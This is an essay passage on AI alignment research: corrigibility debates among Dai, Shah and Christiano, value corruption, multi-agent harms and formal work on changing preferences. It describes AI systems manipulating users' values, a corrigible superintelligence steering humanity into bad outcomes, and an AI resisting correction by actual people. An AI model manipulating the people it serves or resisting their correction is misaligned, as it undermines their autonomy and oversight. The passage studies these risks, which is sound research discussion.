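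Dai warns in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving the problems leaders can see may bring a release forward. This seems to apply to intent alignment, since company leaders don't want to lose control of their own systems. If he is right, success at intent alignment would leave researchers less time to prepare for the user's failures. That is a reason to start on both problems before either is solved, not a reason to release unaligned AI.

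### Users who do not care

Many of the replies so far rely on a user who wants to protect their own values, which Shah recognized as a weak point. If the people in charge of an AI thought it important to work out how to reason about values, he expected a well-motivated AI to help them, and he thought that people freed from worries about food, shelter and disease could make progress over a long time. If they did not think it important, he was "very pessimistic" that the AI would do anything about it.

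Shah doubted that better engineering could solve the problem. An AI that protects people against their considered wishes has to get its instructions from somewhere else, and he asked why anyone would choose to use it. He therefore treated it as a social coordination problem. People would have to agree, perhaps through norms and laws, to be careful with AI and to deliberate before doing anything irreversible. Shah was weakly optimistic that they would, because he thought it easier to make rules for things that nobody is doing yet, and because people may accept a delay to one benefit if they will soon enjoy another.

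Dai replied that the same reasoning would make intent alignment less urgent too, since people could agree to delay AI until researchers had solved it. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and so would be harder to stop. Dai noted that there had also been a time when nobody was developing AI, and asked whether it would have been reasonable then to expect people to agree to hold back.

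Shah also hoped that most of the power would lie with overseers, so that careless users could hurt themselves but not everyone else. That would protect the public from users but give a few people great power, which Shah agreed with Dai could corrupt them. This objection still stands. Intent alignment gives people an assistant that will help them protect their values if they ask, or if they would want it on reflection, but it gives indifferent people no reason to start caring.

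### Questions that corrupt the person asked

An uncertain AI is supposed to ask the user before it acts, but Dai warned that its questions can themselves corrupt the user. An AI that asks more questions therefore isn't necessarily safer.

Shah replied that a person who thought of the same question alone would presumably be corrupted too, so the danger does not come from the AI. An AI could also hold back risky questions while it helped people develop a theory of which ones were safe. But a person thinks of only a few dangerous questions in a lifetime, whereas an AI that generates thousands of questions and selects the most informative will find more. And it can't hold back the risky ones without some idea of what makes a question risky, which is what the theory was supposed to provide.

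Waiting can also be difficult. It seems sensible for an AI to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it knows what its user values, but Dai pointed out that what counts as high-impact depends on those values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think they should spend everything they have on stopping technology that leads to the settlement of space, and would then see a year spent on anything else as an irreversible loss. Shah proposed a looser rule, that an AI should get approval for anything people would find crazy. Employees usually have a sense of what needs their manager's approval, and an AI could similarly stay close to the status quo.

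Shah's rule should work for most everyday decisions, and it lets the AI be useful without a complete theory of value. It is weakest when the status quo is changing fast, and Dai's objection still applies in those cases. An AI might then face many unfamiliar decisions at once, with little chance to postpone the dangerous questions and no settled practice to fall back on.

### Whether corrigibility can work against safety

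Dai went further and argued that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety. A corrigible AI must not resist when the people in charge change its goals. If a persuasive argument corrupts its user's values and the user tells it to adopt the new ones, the AI will comply. Dai proposed an alternative design in which the AI takes its goals from an idealised version of people. That AI should refuse such a change, because actual people might already be corrupted in ways it can't detect.

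Christiano answered that a corrigible AI is always corrigible to someone, and designers can choose whom. If actual people are too easy to corrupt, the AI could answer to people in safe surroundings or to an idealised human. This removes the contradiction in principle but doesn't show that designers can build such a system. Dai noted that even idealised people might make mistakes. He also thought that corrigibility might make it harder for AI systems to be transparent to one another and so to cooperate.

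An AI that answers to an idealised person is also harder to correct, because only actual people can notice its errors and press its off switch. If it is mistaken about what the idealised person would say, it will resist the actual people who try to correct it. Designers have to decide whether they are more afraid of a corrupted user or of a faulty AI. Christiano's preference for the current user seems safer for any AI they don't yet understand well, though Dai's tension remains for any AI that answers to ordinary people.

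A more recent proposal, from the AI safety researcher Max Harms, is to train an AI whose only goal is corrigibility. According to notes on Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with Harms, this would create "amoral" agents, and Harms calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow AI development down. Such an agent would have no other values that could lead it to resist a user whose judgement had failed. Harms also said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full time, so even the step meant to come first has had little direct study.

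### The superintelligent messiah

The writer Alex Zhu devised a scenario in which a corrigible AI leads people to disaster with their approval at every step. Zhu began with a charismatic messiah who sincerely wants to help his followers, listens to their criticism, is open about his plans and helps them understand what they want. The messiah never has to force anyone to do anything, but he might believe that his followers should all drink cyanide, and they might happily do it.

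In the AI version, a superintelligent system acts only in ways its operators would approve of. It defuses a global crisis, cures diseases and ends hunger. Then it offers people a new life as digital minds in a virtual world, and 90% of humanity soon accepts. They ask it to make that world wonderful, and within a few years they have all chosen to spend eternity in tranquil bliss. Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher notices the suffering of wild animals and asks for help. The AI agrees that the others would have cared about the animals if they had thought about it first. But they now strongly disapprove of any disturbance, and the philosopher's share of the computing power is too small to rescue the animals.

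Christiano asked why these people, who had far more time to think and had increased their own intelligence, would decide so much worse than people would today. He also asked what the story had to do with AI, since a civilisation could go the same way through ordinary technological progress. He added that if the AI was choosing its actions in order to change people, it was doing almost exactly what corrigibility is supposed to rule out. Zhu had claimed that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into "yes-men", but withdrew the claim after Christiano explained that such an AI picks the action a person would approve of when shown it, and does not try to win more approval later.

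The rest of the scenario doesn't depend on that incentive. Zhu thought people could enthusiastically accept every suggestion in a long series and end up almost anywhere, and that most of the possible outcomes were bad. Another commenter gave a smaller example, in which someone asks an AI to help them survive and it converts them to a religion because a congregation would support them. The overseer regards this as education, so nobody stops it. It is hard to say whether the AI has manipulated its user, because there is no agreed line between manipulation and helpful information.

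One critic argued that corrigibility would still help a great deal. If a corrigible messiah poisoned a few followers, the others could tell him to stop, and he would. Zhu agreed, and accepted that a corrigible superintelligence would probably avoid wiping people out, but people could still settle on the wrong values and lose most of the good the future could have contained. The critic accepted this too. In their view, a corrigible AI relies on its users' philosophical competence instead of its own, so people should first use it to make the world stable and then take their time over the larger questions.

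That is close to what Christiano and Shah hoped for, and it is a strong reason to work on intent alignment, because people whose AI isn't trying to help them may never get the chance to reflect. But it supports putting alignment first only if people will stop to think before making irreversible choices, which an AI that defers to them can't guarantee. Zhu suggested that someone is competent enough to be trusted with such an AI if they can follow a series of suggestions, each of which they enthusiastically endorse, and end up better off. Zhu was unsure whether any human would pass this test.

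## The argument that one system and one user is too small a model

The debate so far has concerned one AI and the person it serves. But even if everyone had an aligned AI, people would still compete with, persuade and imitate one another, and some human weaknesses, such as getting drawn into arms races, appear only between people. Dai and several later writers argue that perfectly aligning each AI with its own user would leave these weaknesses in place and might give people better tools for exploiting them.

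### Changing other people's values on purpose

Dai's second neglected problem arises in a world of many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned with different owners. An owner can gain by using an AI to change what other people value, for example by making them more loyal to the owner's cause. The owner has this incentive even when the others lose more than the owner gains. The manipulating AI may be perfectly aligned with its owner.

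Dai thought attackers had an advantage because they can easily measure success. A manipulating AI only has to check whether the target has accepted the intended values or started to act in ways that benefit its owner. (Experiments on AI persuasion measure success in much the same way.) A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and there is no agreed line between them. Training the defender on examples doesn't avoid this problem, because someone has to label them.

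Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone receives 1,000 messages that bear on their values, and 50 are manipulative. Their AI blocks 90% of the manipulative messages and, by mistake, 10% of the honest ones. It blocks 45 manipulative messages and misses 5, but it also blocks 95 honest ones, about two-thirds of everything it blocks. A stricter filter would catch more manipulation but also block more honest messages. The strictest would cut off all contact, even with friends, because they might be repeating what someone else's AI had told them. Dai thought such isolation would greatly harm a person's moral development.

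Dai's other asymmetry is that this harm matters only to people who want to keep learning. Someone who is certain that nothing matters except the glory of their god sees no need for moral development, so they can tell their AI to block anything that might change their values, but someone with complex values and real moral doubts has to stay open to argument, which leaves them exposed. If each tries to change the other, the closed-minded person has a substantial advantage. Values could then spread because they are hard to change, whatever their merits.

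The attacker's advantage is probably smaller than Dai's description suggests. People may profess a new value to be polite, or drop it within a month, so a manipulator who wants lasting change has to wait to find out whether it worked. Societies also restrict some deception without judging every message. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, cites laws against false advertising and racketeering as precedents. But such laws would not cover an AI that sincerely makes an accurate but one-sided case.

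Well-meaning people can also be tempted to manipulate others. Dai admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. A reader asked why he should worry about people who didn't mind having their values corrupted. Dai replied that not minding was probably an error, and that an AI that helped them correct it would benefit everyone. But to do this safely, the AI would have to distinguish correcting someone's values from manipulating them, which the defending AI could not reliably do.

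### When every AI does its job and everyone loses

Users can also harm one another without changing anyone's values, as in Dai's example of the aligned AI that is good mainly at designing nuclear weapons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries each get 10 units of value if neither builds the weapons and 4 if both do. If only one builds them, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so an AI that serves its own country will advise it to build. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries end up with 4 units instead of 10.

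The AI didn't create the conflict between the countries, but if it had been equally good at diplomacy, a treaty might have come before the weapons. One reader thought that a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction, would soon acquire the skills it lacked so that it could serve its user better. Dai agreed that adding the missing skills was one possible solution. Another was to start with an AI that is especially good at coordinating with other AIs, so that before anyone built the AI that designs the weapons, they could agree not to develop them. He wondered, though, whether corrigibility would let any user override such an agreement, in which case it would last only as long as every user wanted it to.

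Dai expected several approaches to alignment to speed up progress most on problems whose answers are easy to check. He compared intellectual problems to the *polynomial hierarchy*, a classification of problems in computer science. Problems low in the hierarchy have answers that are easy to check once found. Higher up, checking an answer can mean considering every possible objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. Weapons design resembles the low problems, because a test shows whether the weapon works. Dai suspected that philosophical progress is mostly higher up or outside the hierarchy. He argued by analogy and offered no measurements. He was also comparing aligned AI with having no AI at all, and accepted that aligned AI could still be much better than unaligned AI.

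Critch and Russell make a more general case against treating humanity as one person with one machine. They call the standard alignment problem "single/single delegation", in which one person relies on one system. They add cases in which many people rely on one system or on many. When there are many systems, they can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each undoing the others' work. Harm can also occur when no one in particular is responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

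One of their fictional stories shows how tests on individuals can miss a weakness. A company tests a chatbot that advises people about stress, and after six months almost no one regrets using it. The chatbot then becomes popular with groups of friends. It often tells users to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and they take this advice more seriously when their friends have received it too. Whole groups leave their jobs or drop out of college. The test could not have revealed this effect because the company did not recruit groups of friends for it.

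Another of Critch and Russell's stories supports the argument less well. In it, an email assistant learns that people use its suggestions more when it makes them nervous about offending others, and over several years it leaves much of the population anxious and distrustful. The assistant was already failing the person who used it, so better alignment with each user might have prevented the wider harm.

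Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested in simulation whether helping one person can harm another. A user and a bystander move around a small grid towards their own goals, while an assistant trained only to help the user moves boxes to clear or block paths. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions affected the next three steps, then compared this with a version in which the assistant acted at random. Across eight combinations of abilities and training objectives, each tested on 100 layouts, the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant in between 27% and 96% of layouts.

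The assistants that did the most and the least harm could both freeze the bystander for three steps. The most harmful one worked out the user's goal and pursued it. The least harmful one tried to increase the user's influence over future events, which it calculated by assuming that the bystander would move at random. Yang and colleagues suspect that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the second had already allowed for them.

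The lower figures are weak evidence of harm, because an assistant that helped and hindered the bystander equally often would score about 50%. The 96% result is much stronger evidence. The researchers also trained an assistant to increase both people's influence. The bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's influence, but the user reached fewer goals. Nobody in the grid has values to corrupt, so the experiment supports the broad claim about bystanders but not Dai's claim about manipulation.

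### Morality as a competition for status

The "morality is scary" entry on Dai's 2025 list comes from a post he wrote in 2021. He thought many alignment researchers imagine that people know they are confused about morality and are willing to reason their way to better values. In his view, this describes moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but few other people. He quoted Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which describes morality as a "virtue game" in which people gain status by displaying whatever their group counts as virtue. This can encourage generosity, but a group can come to admire almost anything. Storr's examples include Marie Stopes, the British birth-control campaigner, who also wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children.

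Large differences between societies and periods suggest that people absorb much of their morality from those around them. Storr also cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous, but this is weak evidence about status because someone who gives a kidney to a sibling can hardly do so anonymously.

If Dai is right, an aligned AI could entrench bad values at its user's request. Someone who asks for help in becoming more moral may partly want fewer doubts about what they already believe, and the AI would oblige. Protecting such users one at a time would be difficult, because other people reward them for their certainty. Dai wrote that part of him was more scared of many futures in which researchers had solved alignment than of one in which AI wiped out life.

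One commenter replied that nearly everyone's morality works like a status game, and that philosophers merely belong to a group that awards status differently. Dai agreed, and worried about what would happen once everyone used AI advisers to play these games, including moral philosophy. The commenter also proposed that people already have true values, which are largely genetic and fixed, and that moral reflection and status games determine only which values they pretend to have. The commenter argued that an AI that disrupted someone's reflection would already have failed at single-user alignment, so researchers should solve that problem first.

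Dai found the last point reasonable but asked why he should believe that values are fixed. The commenter had not written up the theory and could point only loosely to related ideas. If the theory is true, manipulation can't corrupt what people really value. But people also act on the values they profess, and the commenter accepted that whatever concern people have for others has not prevented atrocities in the name of morality. An AI that learned from people's words and actions would have to work out which of their values were pretence before the theory could help it.

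The commenter also suggested that aligned AI could at least give each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. Nobody could simulate an existing person in these utopias without their consent. Dai doubted that isolated worlds would suit people who spend so much of their lives competing for status, and feared that some would create low-status people to dominate. The commenter granted that this could be bad, but still preferred it to extinction.

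### When society no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI disobeying its instructions. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour, which gives people money to spend on what they want. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

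If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that insist on human involvement will fall behind those that don't, and those that remain will have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Solving the problem in one area can make it worse in another. For example, if a government shares out the wealth that AI produces, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them.

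Their account of culture bears most directly on human judgement. Some ideas spread because they benefit the people who hold them, and others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Until now, the harm an idea could do has been limited because communities it badly damaged tended to lose out to others, and the idea declined with them. AI could keep such an idea going without human believers and try out new versions faster than people learned to resist them. Even an assistant loyal to its user would be advising someone whose beliefs and tastes came from that culture.

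Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AIs, and researching "ecosystem alignment", which is how to preserve human values in a whole society of people and machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AIs. Those who lose influence at that stage would lose it to other people whose assistants are working as intended.

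In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. They don't show that this plausible pressure would overcome every counter-pressure. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it isn't especially reassuring, because Jedlička also predicts that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

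### Whether better cooperation would be enough

A critic of Dai's 2018 post asked why the corruption of values deserved special attention. AIs aligned with different people might also get into an arms race, and both dangers seem to be examples of how competing AIs can do harm even if each is aligned. The critic thought it more important to keep people out of such contests, but admitted that this looked particularly difficult. Much of the case for looking beyond a single user concerns harm from competition of this kind. The weapons example and gradual disempowerment are both failures to cooperate, and neither requires anyone's values to change.

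Dai replied that AIs might solve the general problem by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging into a single system in a way that both sides could verify. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how strong each side was beforehand. He expected the side with simple values and no doubts to be stronger in a contest over values.

Suppose two groups have 100 units of resources between them. If they fight over each other's values, the closed-minded group expects to end up with 50 and the open-minded group with 20, and the fight destroys the other 30. If they merge instead and share those 30 units equally, the closed-minded group gets 65 and the open-minded group 35. Both do better than they would by fighting, but the closed-minded group keeps the 30-unit lead that manipulation would have given it. A group with a near-monopoly on powerful AI would hardly need to bargain.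 *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that powerful aligned AI would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree in the people who controlled it.

Bargaining also depends on honest information about what each side wants. In the 2021 discussion, the commenter who proposed private utopias suggested that AI could choose an outcome by bargaining on everyone's behalf, and that everyone would die if no agreement was possible. People would have reason to exaggerate their demands, so each would have an AI "lawyer" to present their case. Dai pointed out that the lawyers would also have reason to exaggerate. A lawyer could claim that a tolerable outcome was worse than death to rule it out and get a better one. If too many lawyers did this, no acceptable outcome would be left, so the scheme would always carry some risk of killing everyone.

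Honest bargaining can still go wrong if someone's judgement is poor. Critch and Russell give the example of a bet, which looks good to both parties although only one of them can really expect to gain. A mediator may be able to close a deal only by proposing something that one side wrongly believes is in its interest. If the mediator insists on treating both sides equally over time, the side with the mistaken belief may walk away. People could ask their AIs to find a better way to bargain, but that would work only if the AIs were good at such problems, which seem to be partly philosophical.

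## Whether a person's own values can be wrong

Dai's worry about corrupted values assumes that people can be wrong about what they value, not only about the facts. A reader of his 2018 post doubted that this made sense. If an image classifier labels a cat as a dog, the label is wrong because the animal is a cat. But an aligned AI takes its standard from the user's values, so there seems to be nothing to check those values against.

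The reader considered one possible standard by which people's values could be wrong, an objective morality, and said that in that case designers should align AI with it and not with anyone's values. They accepted that their own values might be inconsistent and changeable, but thought that was a different problem.

### Which values deserve authority

Dai had no formal account of what the mistake would be. But he suspected that people's responses are close to random outside a small range of situations. If so, he didn't think those responses should count as anyone's real values, or that an AI should try to maximise them.

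The reader asked whether any basic value is less arbitrary than a random one. The reader argued that if someone values X only because it leads to Y, then Y is what they really value, and a value with no further reason behind it is arbitrary by definition. Dai replied that people regard some values as less arbitrary than others. He contrasted values that someone learned as a child about familiar situations, or that have a deep philosophical justification, with a value that exists only because a cosmic ray hit the person's brain. He thought random extrapolations were more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

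This reply assumes only that people trust some of their values more than others, so it doesn't require an objective morality. But in less extreme cases, a value's origin is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Childhood values depend on the accident of where someone grew up, and even a value that came from a misleading argument has reasons behind it. Dai therefore also appealed to philosophical reasoning, which might show whether there is a right way to extend our more sensible values to new cases.

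### Indifferent or unsure

If people are indifferent between completely alien outcomes, as the reader expected to be, an AI can do no harm by choosing either. If an argument then persuaded the reader to prefer one, they thought it would have changed their beliefs, not their values. For example, they were unsure whether to prefer spending on education or on healthcare, mainly because they couldn't predict the results.

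Indifference and uncertainty can look alike, but adding a small bonus to one option shows which it is. Someone who is indifferent between two holidays will take whichever is a pound cheaper, but someone who can't work out whether to save a species or a language won't choose based on a pound's difference. An AI that mistook this uncertainty for indifference would treat trivial reasons as enough to settle the choice.

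In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how steady people's moral judgements are. They repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many children depended on them and how many years of life they stood to gain. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard.

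At least some of these people either lacked a fixed set of values or didn't report it perfectly. But the study doesn't show that their values were random. Participants couldn't say that the patients had equal claims, so some may have been indifferent and picked either. Keswani and colleagues also found that some people came to rely on fewer factors over time, which could be a considered change of mind or fatigue. Repeating a question can reveal unsteady judgement, but not a bias that produces the same wrong answer every time.

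### Creatures in a computer game

Dai gives a harder test, a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures evolve by accident. His questions include whether the owner may delete the game if the program could rebuild the same world, creatures included, from a number called a *pseudorandom seed*. He also asks whether it matters that other copies will keep running elsewhere in the galaxy, and whether the owner must give the creatures happier lives than they would have had naturally.

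He put these questions to cousin_it, who trusted instinct to stop people from acting on dangerous theories. Few people have any instinct about pseudorandom seeds. They can reach an answer by reflecting, but it may be a bad one. One commenter borrowed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle that the worst crime is to irreversibly destroy something unique. Under this principle, the owner may stop the game after saving it, as long as someone might resume it, and may delete identical copies if the resources are needed to preserve unique things. The commenter wasn't sure what the principle implied about the seed.

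Dai tested the principle on a universe containing only two isolated computers, each with one creature living in it. One creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. Dai thought the principle would allow this, since the first creature never had access to the other's knowledge and so would lose nothing unique. He then supposed that the first creature could observe the other, which was suffering terribly with no foreseeable end. The principle would now require the first creature to keep the other alive as a source of knowledge, regardless of its suffering. The commenter replied that they had never meant the principle to cover every imaginable case.

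Dai's objection relies on a gut feeling that suffering matters, even though the situation is at least as strange as the original game. Some instincts therefore seem to remain useful in unfamiliar situations, probably because what they respond to is still familiar. Reflection helped by bringing up a case where the principle and the feeling conflicted. Dai tentatively thought the owner should stop the game only if the creatures would otherwise have more bad experiences than good ones and their value to society didn't make up for it. He was "really unsure", and agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but he saw no alternative to learning to do it better.

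The example suggests a modest sense in which someone's values can be wrong. An owner might delete the game because of a principle they would give up as soon as someone described the suffering creature. They would then be mistaken by their own standards. If an owner heard about the suffering and kept the principle, we would need some other standard to call them mistaken.

### Errors that come to light too late

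Another commenter posed a dilemma. If people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, nobody can solve the problem, because solving it requires identifying those situations. But if people can identify them, as they can with social media addiction, their complete values already include the correction, and an AI that accurately modelled those values would also model the correction.

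The dilemma leaves out the time it takes to find an error. The game's owner might need a month of discussion to see what is wrong with the principle, but might delete the creatures on the first day. The error would then do harm even though it was detectable. The commenter could reply that an AI with an accurate model of the owner would predict the later verdict. That would solve the problem in principle, but the AI would have to predict the result of reasoning that nobody had yet done, and then follow its prediction instead of the owner's present instructions.

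People can also learn that their judgement is unreliable on a certain kind of question without knowing which answers are wrong. The kidney study found unreliability of this kind. An AI could respond to such evidence by slowing down or avoiding irreversible choices, even if it couldn't correct the judgement.

But a later verdict is useful only if the error hasn't changed the person who gives it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses this difficulty for "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick a particular option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it influenced would judge themselves better off afterwards, given time to reflect and all the relevant evidence. Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. That person comes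 to love the child and is glad to have adopted. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the values of the person judging it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman had criticised the same reasoning when people apply it to themselves. In Pettigrew's version of one of her examples, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but her future gladness is a bad reason to conceive now.

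One fix is to require approval both before and after the choice, which would rule out nudging someone into parenthood against their present wishes. Pettigrew argues that this fails in other cases, and another of his characters, Cheragh, illustrates one difficulty. She is thinking of writing a novel that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. She has to choose, even though she won't approve of either choice afterwards.

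So "detectable later" escapes the dilemma only for errors that someone can still recognise. A person who accepts a bad argument about the computer game may find the flaw next month, but may not see it if the argument has changed their values.

### When two selves disagree

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a formal version. Most alignment methods assume that a person has a single *reward function*, a rule that scores what happens after each action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

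- the possible states of the outside world
- the person's possible "cognitive states", which include any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate things
- the actions open to the AI
- the probability that each action leads to each new state of the world and of the person
- a separate reward function for each cognitive state

The reward function a person has in one cognitive state can score any action, including one the AI takes while the person is in another state. A sober person can judge what an assistant should do for them when they are drunk, and vice versa. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

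Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant can either leave a user alone every day or influence them every day. Each day scores 6 by the user's present values if the assistant leaves the user alone, and 2 if it influences them. Influence gives the user new values from the second day on. Each day scores 10 by those new values with influence, and 3 without it. The present self wants to be left alone and the new self wants to be influenced, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

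If each day is scored by the values the user holds that day, the better course depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Over one day, leaving the user alone scores 6 and influencing them scores 2. Over two days, both score 12. Over three days, influence scores 22 and leaving them alone scores 18, because the user's later satisfaction under the new values outweighs their initial objection. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for people who have two possible sets of values and can't return to the first after changing. An AI that maximises this total will influence the person if the new values offer a higher average score in the long run and the AI plans far enough ahead.

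They compared eight objectives an AI might pursue. The table shows each one applied to the invented example, assuming that the user's values would stay the same without the assistant.

| Objective | Whose values count | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's on each day | Influences, if it plans for three days or more | Can favour making people easier to satisfy |
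| Final reward | Those the user ends up with | Influences | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the user starts with | Leaves alone | Can lock in bad starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the AI | Leaves alone | Gives up on helping people improve on those values |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's on each day, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves alone | May allow little except inaction |
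| Myopic reward | The user's today, with no planning ahead | Leaves alone | Limits the AI's abilities and can still favour harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Requires someone to decide which values are right |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have | Leaves alone | May allow only inaction |

ParetoUD allows an action only if every possible self rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the actions that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. The influence in the example fails because the user's present self rates it at 2 and being left alone at 6. If the present self rated the influence at 7, it would pass, because both selves would prefer it to being left alone. A good teacher's influence might meet this standard.

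Most of the objectives protect the present self in this example, but Carroll and colleagues show that this isn't always what we want. In one of their cases, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and welcome afterwards. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana off the couch, which she doesn't want while she is tired but appreciates once she has energy. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so a rule that looks only at the scores has to treat them alike, yet most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana.

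We might distinguish them by adding more information, for example that the AI misled Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on leaving such details out. But they doubt that designers could include every relevant detail in practice, and someone would still have to decide which details made an influence illegitimate. They equally doubt that we could discover a single "true" reward function behind a person's changing judgements, which would require an AI to separate people's values from their errors.

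An AI that sticks to a user's original values can still cause the user to lose them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial values will encourage him to become one. He will then hate his life and no longer want to be a poet.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat people who change.

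### Choosing on behalf of changing selves

Philosophers have studied the same conflict in people whose choices will change their own values. Richard Pettigrew spent over a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he thought becoming a parent might change what he cared about. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he asks whether someone in this position should follow their present values, their future values or some mixture.

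His answer is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of his view, compares the present self to someone who decides for the group and will soon hand over to a successor. The present self should give some weight to the values of later selves, because they will live with the results, and perhaps to those of earlier selves who made sacrifices for it. The value of an outcome is then a weighted average of how these selves rate it.

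In the invented example, leaving the user alone creates no new self, so it scores 6 a day. If the present self has weight *w*, influencing the user scores 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 − 8*w*. This equals 6 when *w* is 0.5, so the assistant should leave the user alone if the present self has more than half the weight, and influence them if it has less.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. It points out that a system that learns only from a user's past preferences gives no weight to the user's future self, and might deprive the user of experiences that would have helped them grow. In its model of a population, tying assistants more closely to past preferences made people worse off overall, though updating the assistants quickly might offset some of the harm.

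But a rule for someone choosing their own future may be dangerous when an AI uses it. Under a weighted average, an AI can justify almost any change by making the new self sufficiently pleased with it. One response is to take a "preference-affecting" view, described in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, which favours satisfying existing preferences but is neutral about creating new ones in order to satisfy them. On such a view, the new self's 10 gives the assistant no reason to bring that self into existence. Likewise, Pettigrew's future devotion to his child would give him no reason to adopt.

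The average also requires a common scale for the two selves. A 10 from the new self outweighs a 6 from the present one only if a point means the same to both. If the AI simply asks them for scores, each has a reason to exaggerate, with no natural limit. Carroll and colleagues note that Bob could give conspiracy theories a more negative score to stop the AI from changing him, and that his converted self could respond with a more positive one.

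People also have wishes about their own values. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Giang values seriousness but would like to value it a little less, and could do so by spending more time with a light-hearted friend. This seems to distinguish him from Bob, who doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew rejects such higher-order preferences as a general solution, but Strohmaier's review, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), suggests that they deserved more discussion. These preferences would help an AI recognise some of the influence a user would welcome, though Bob, once converted, may also be pleased that the AI changed him. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and form them partly through interaction with AI, so it is unclear which level should count.

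Susanne Burri raises a further objection in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022). In one example, Fernando can make a binding choice to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that after he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should give more weight to his present self, which is psychologically closer to him. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits.

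Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to argue that Fernanda's later values are morally better and therefore deserve more weight. Pettigrew's method allows this because rationality alone barely restricts the weights, but for the same reason the method doesn't determine what she should do. An AI that weighted her values this way when advising her would need its own view of which were better, and it couldn't get that view just by learning what she wanted at each age.

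## Whether a learning system can tell mistakes from values

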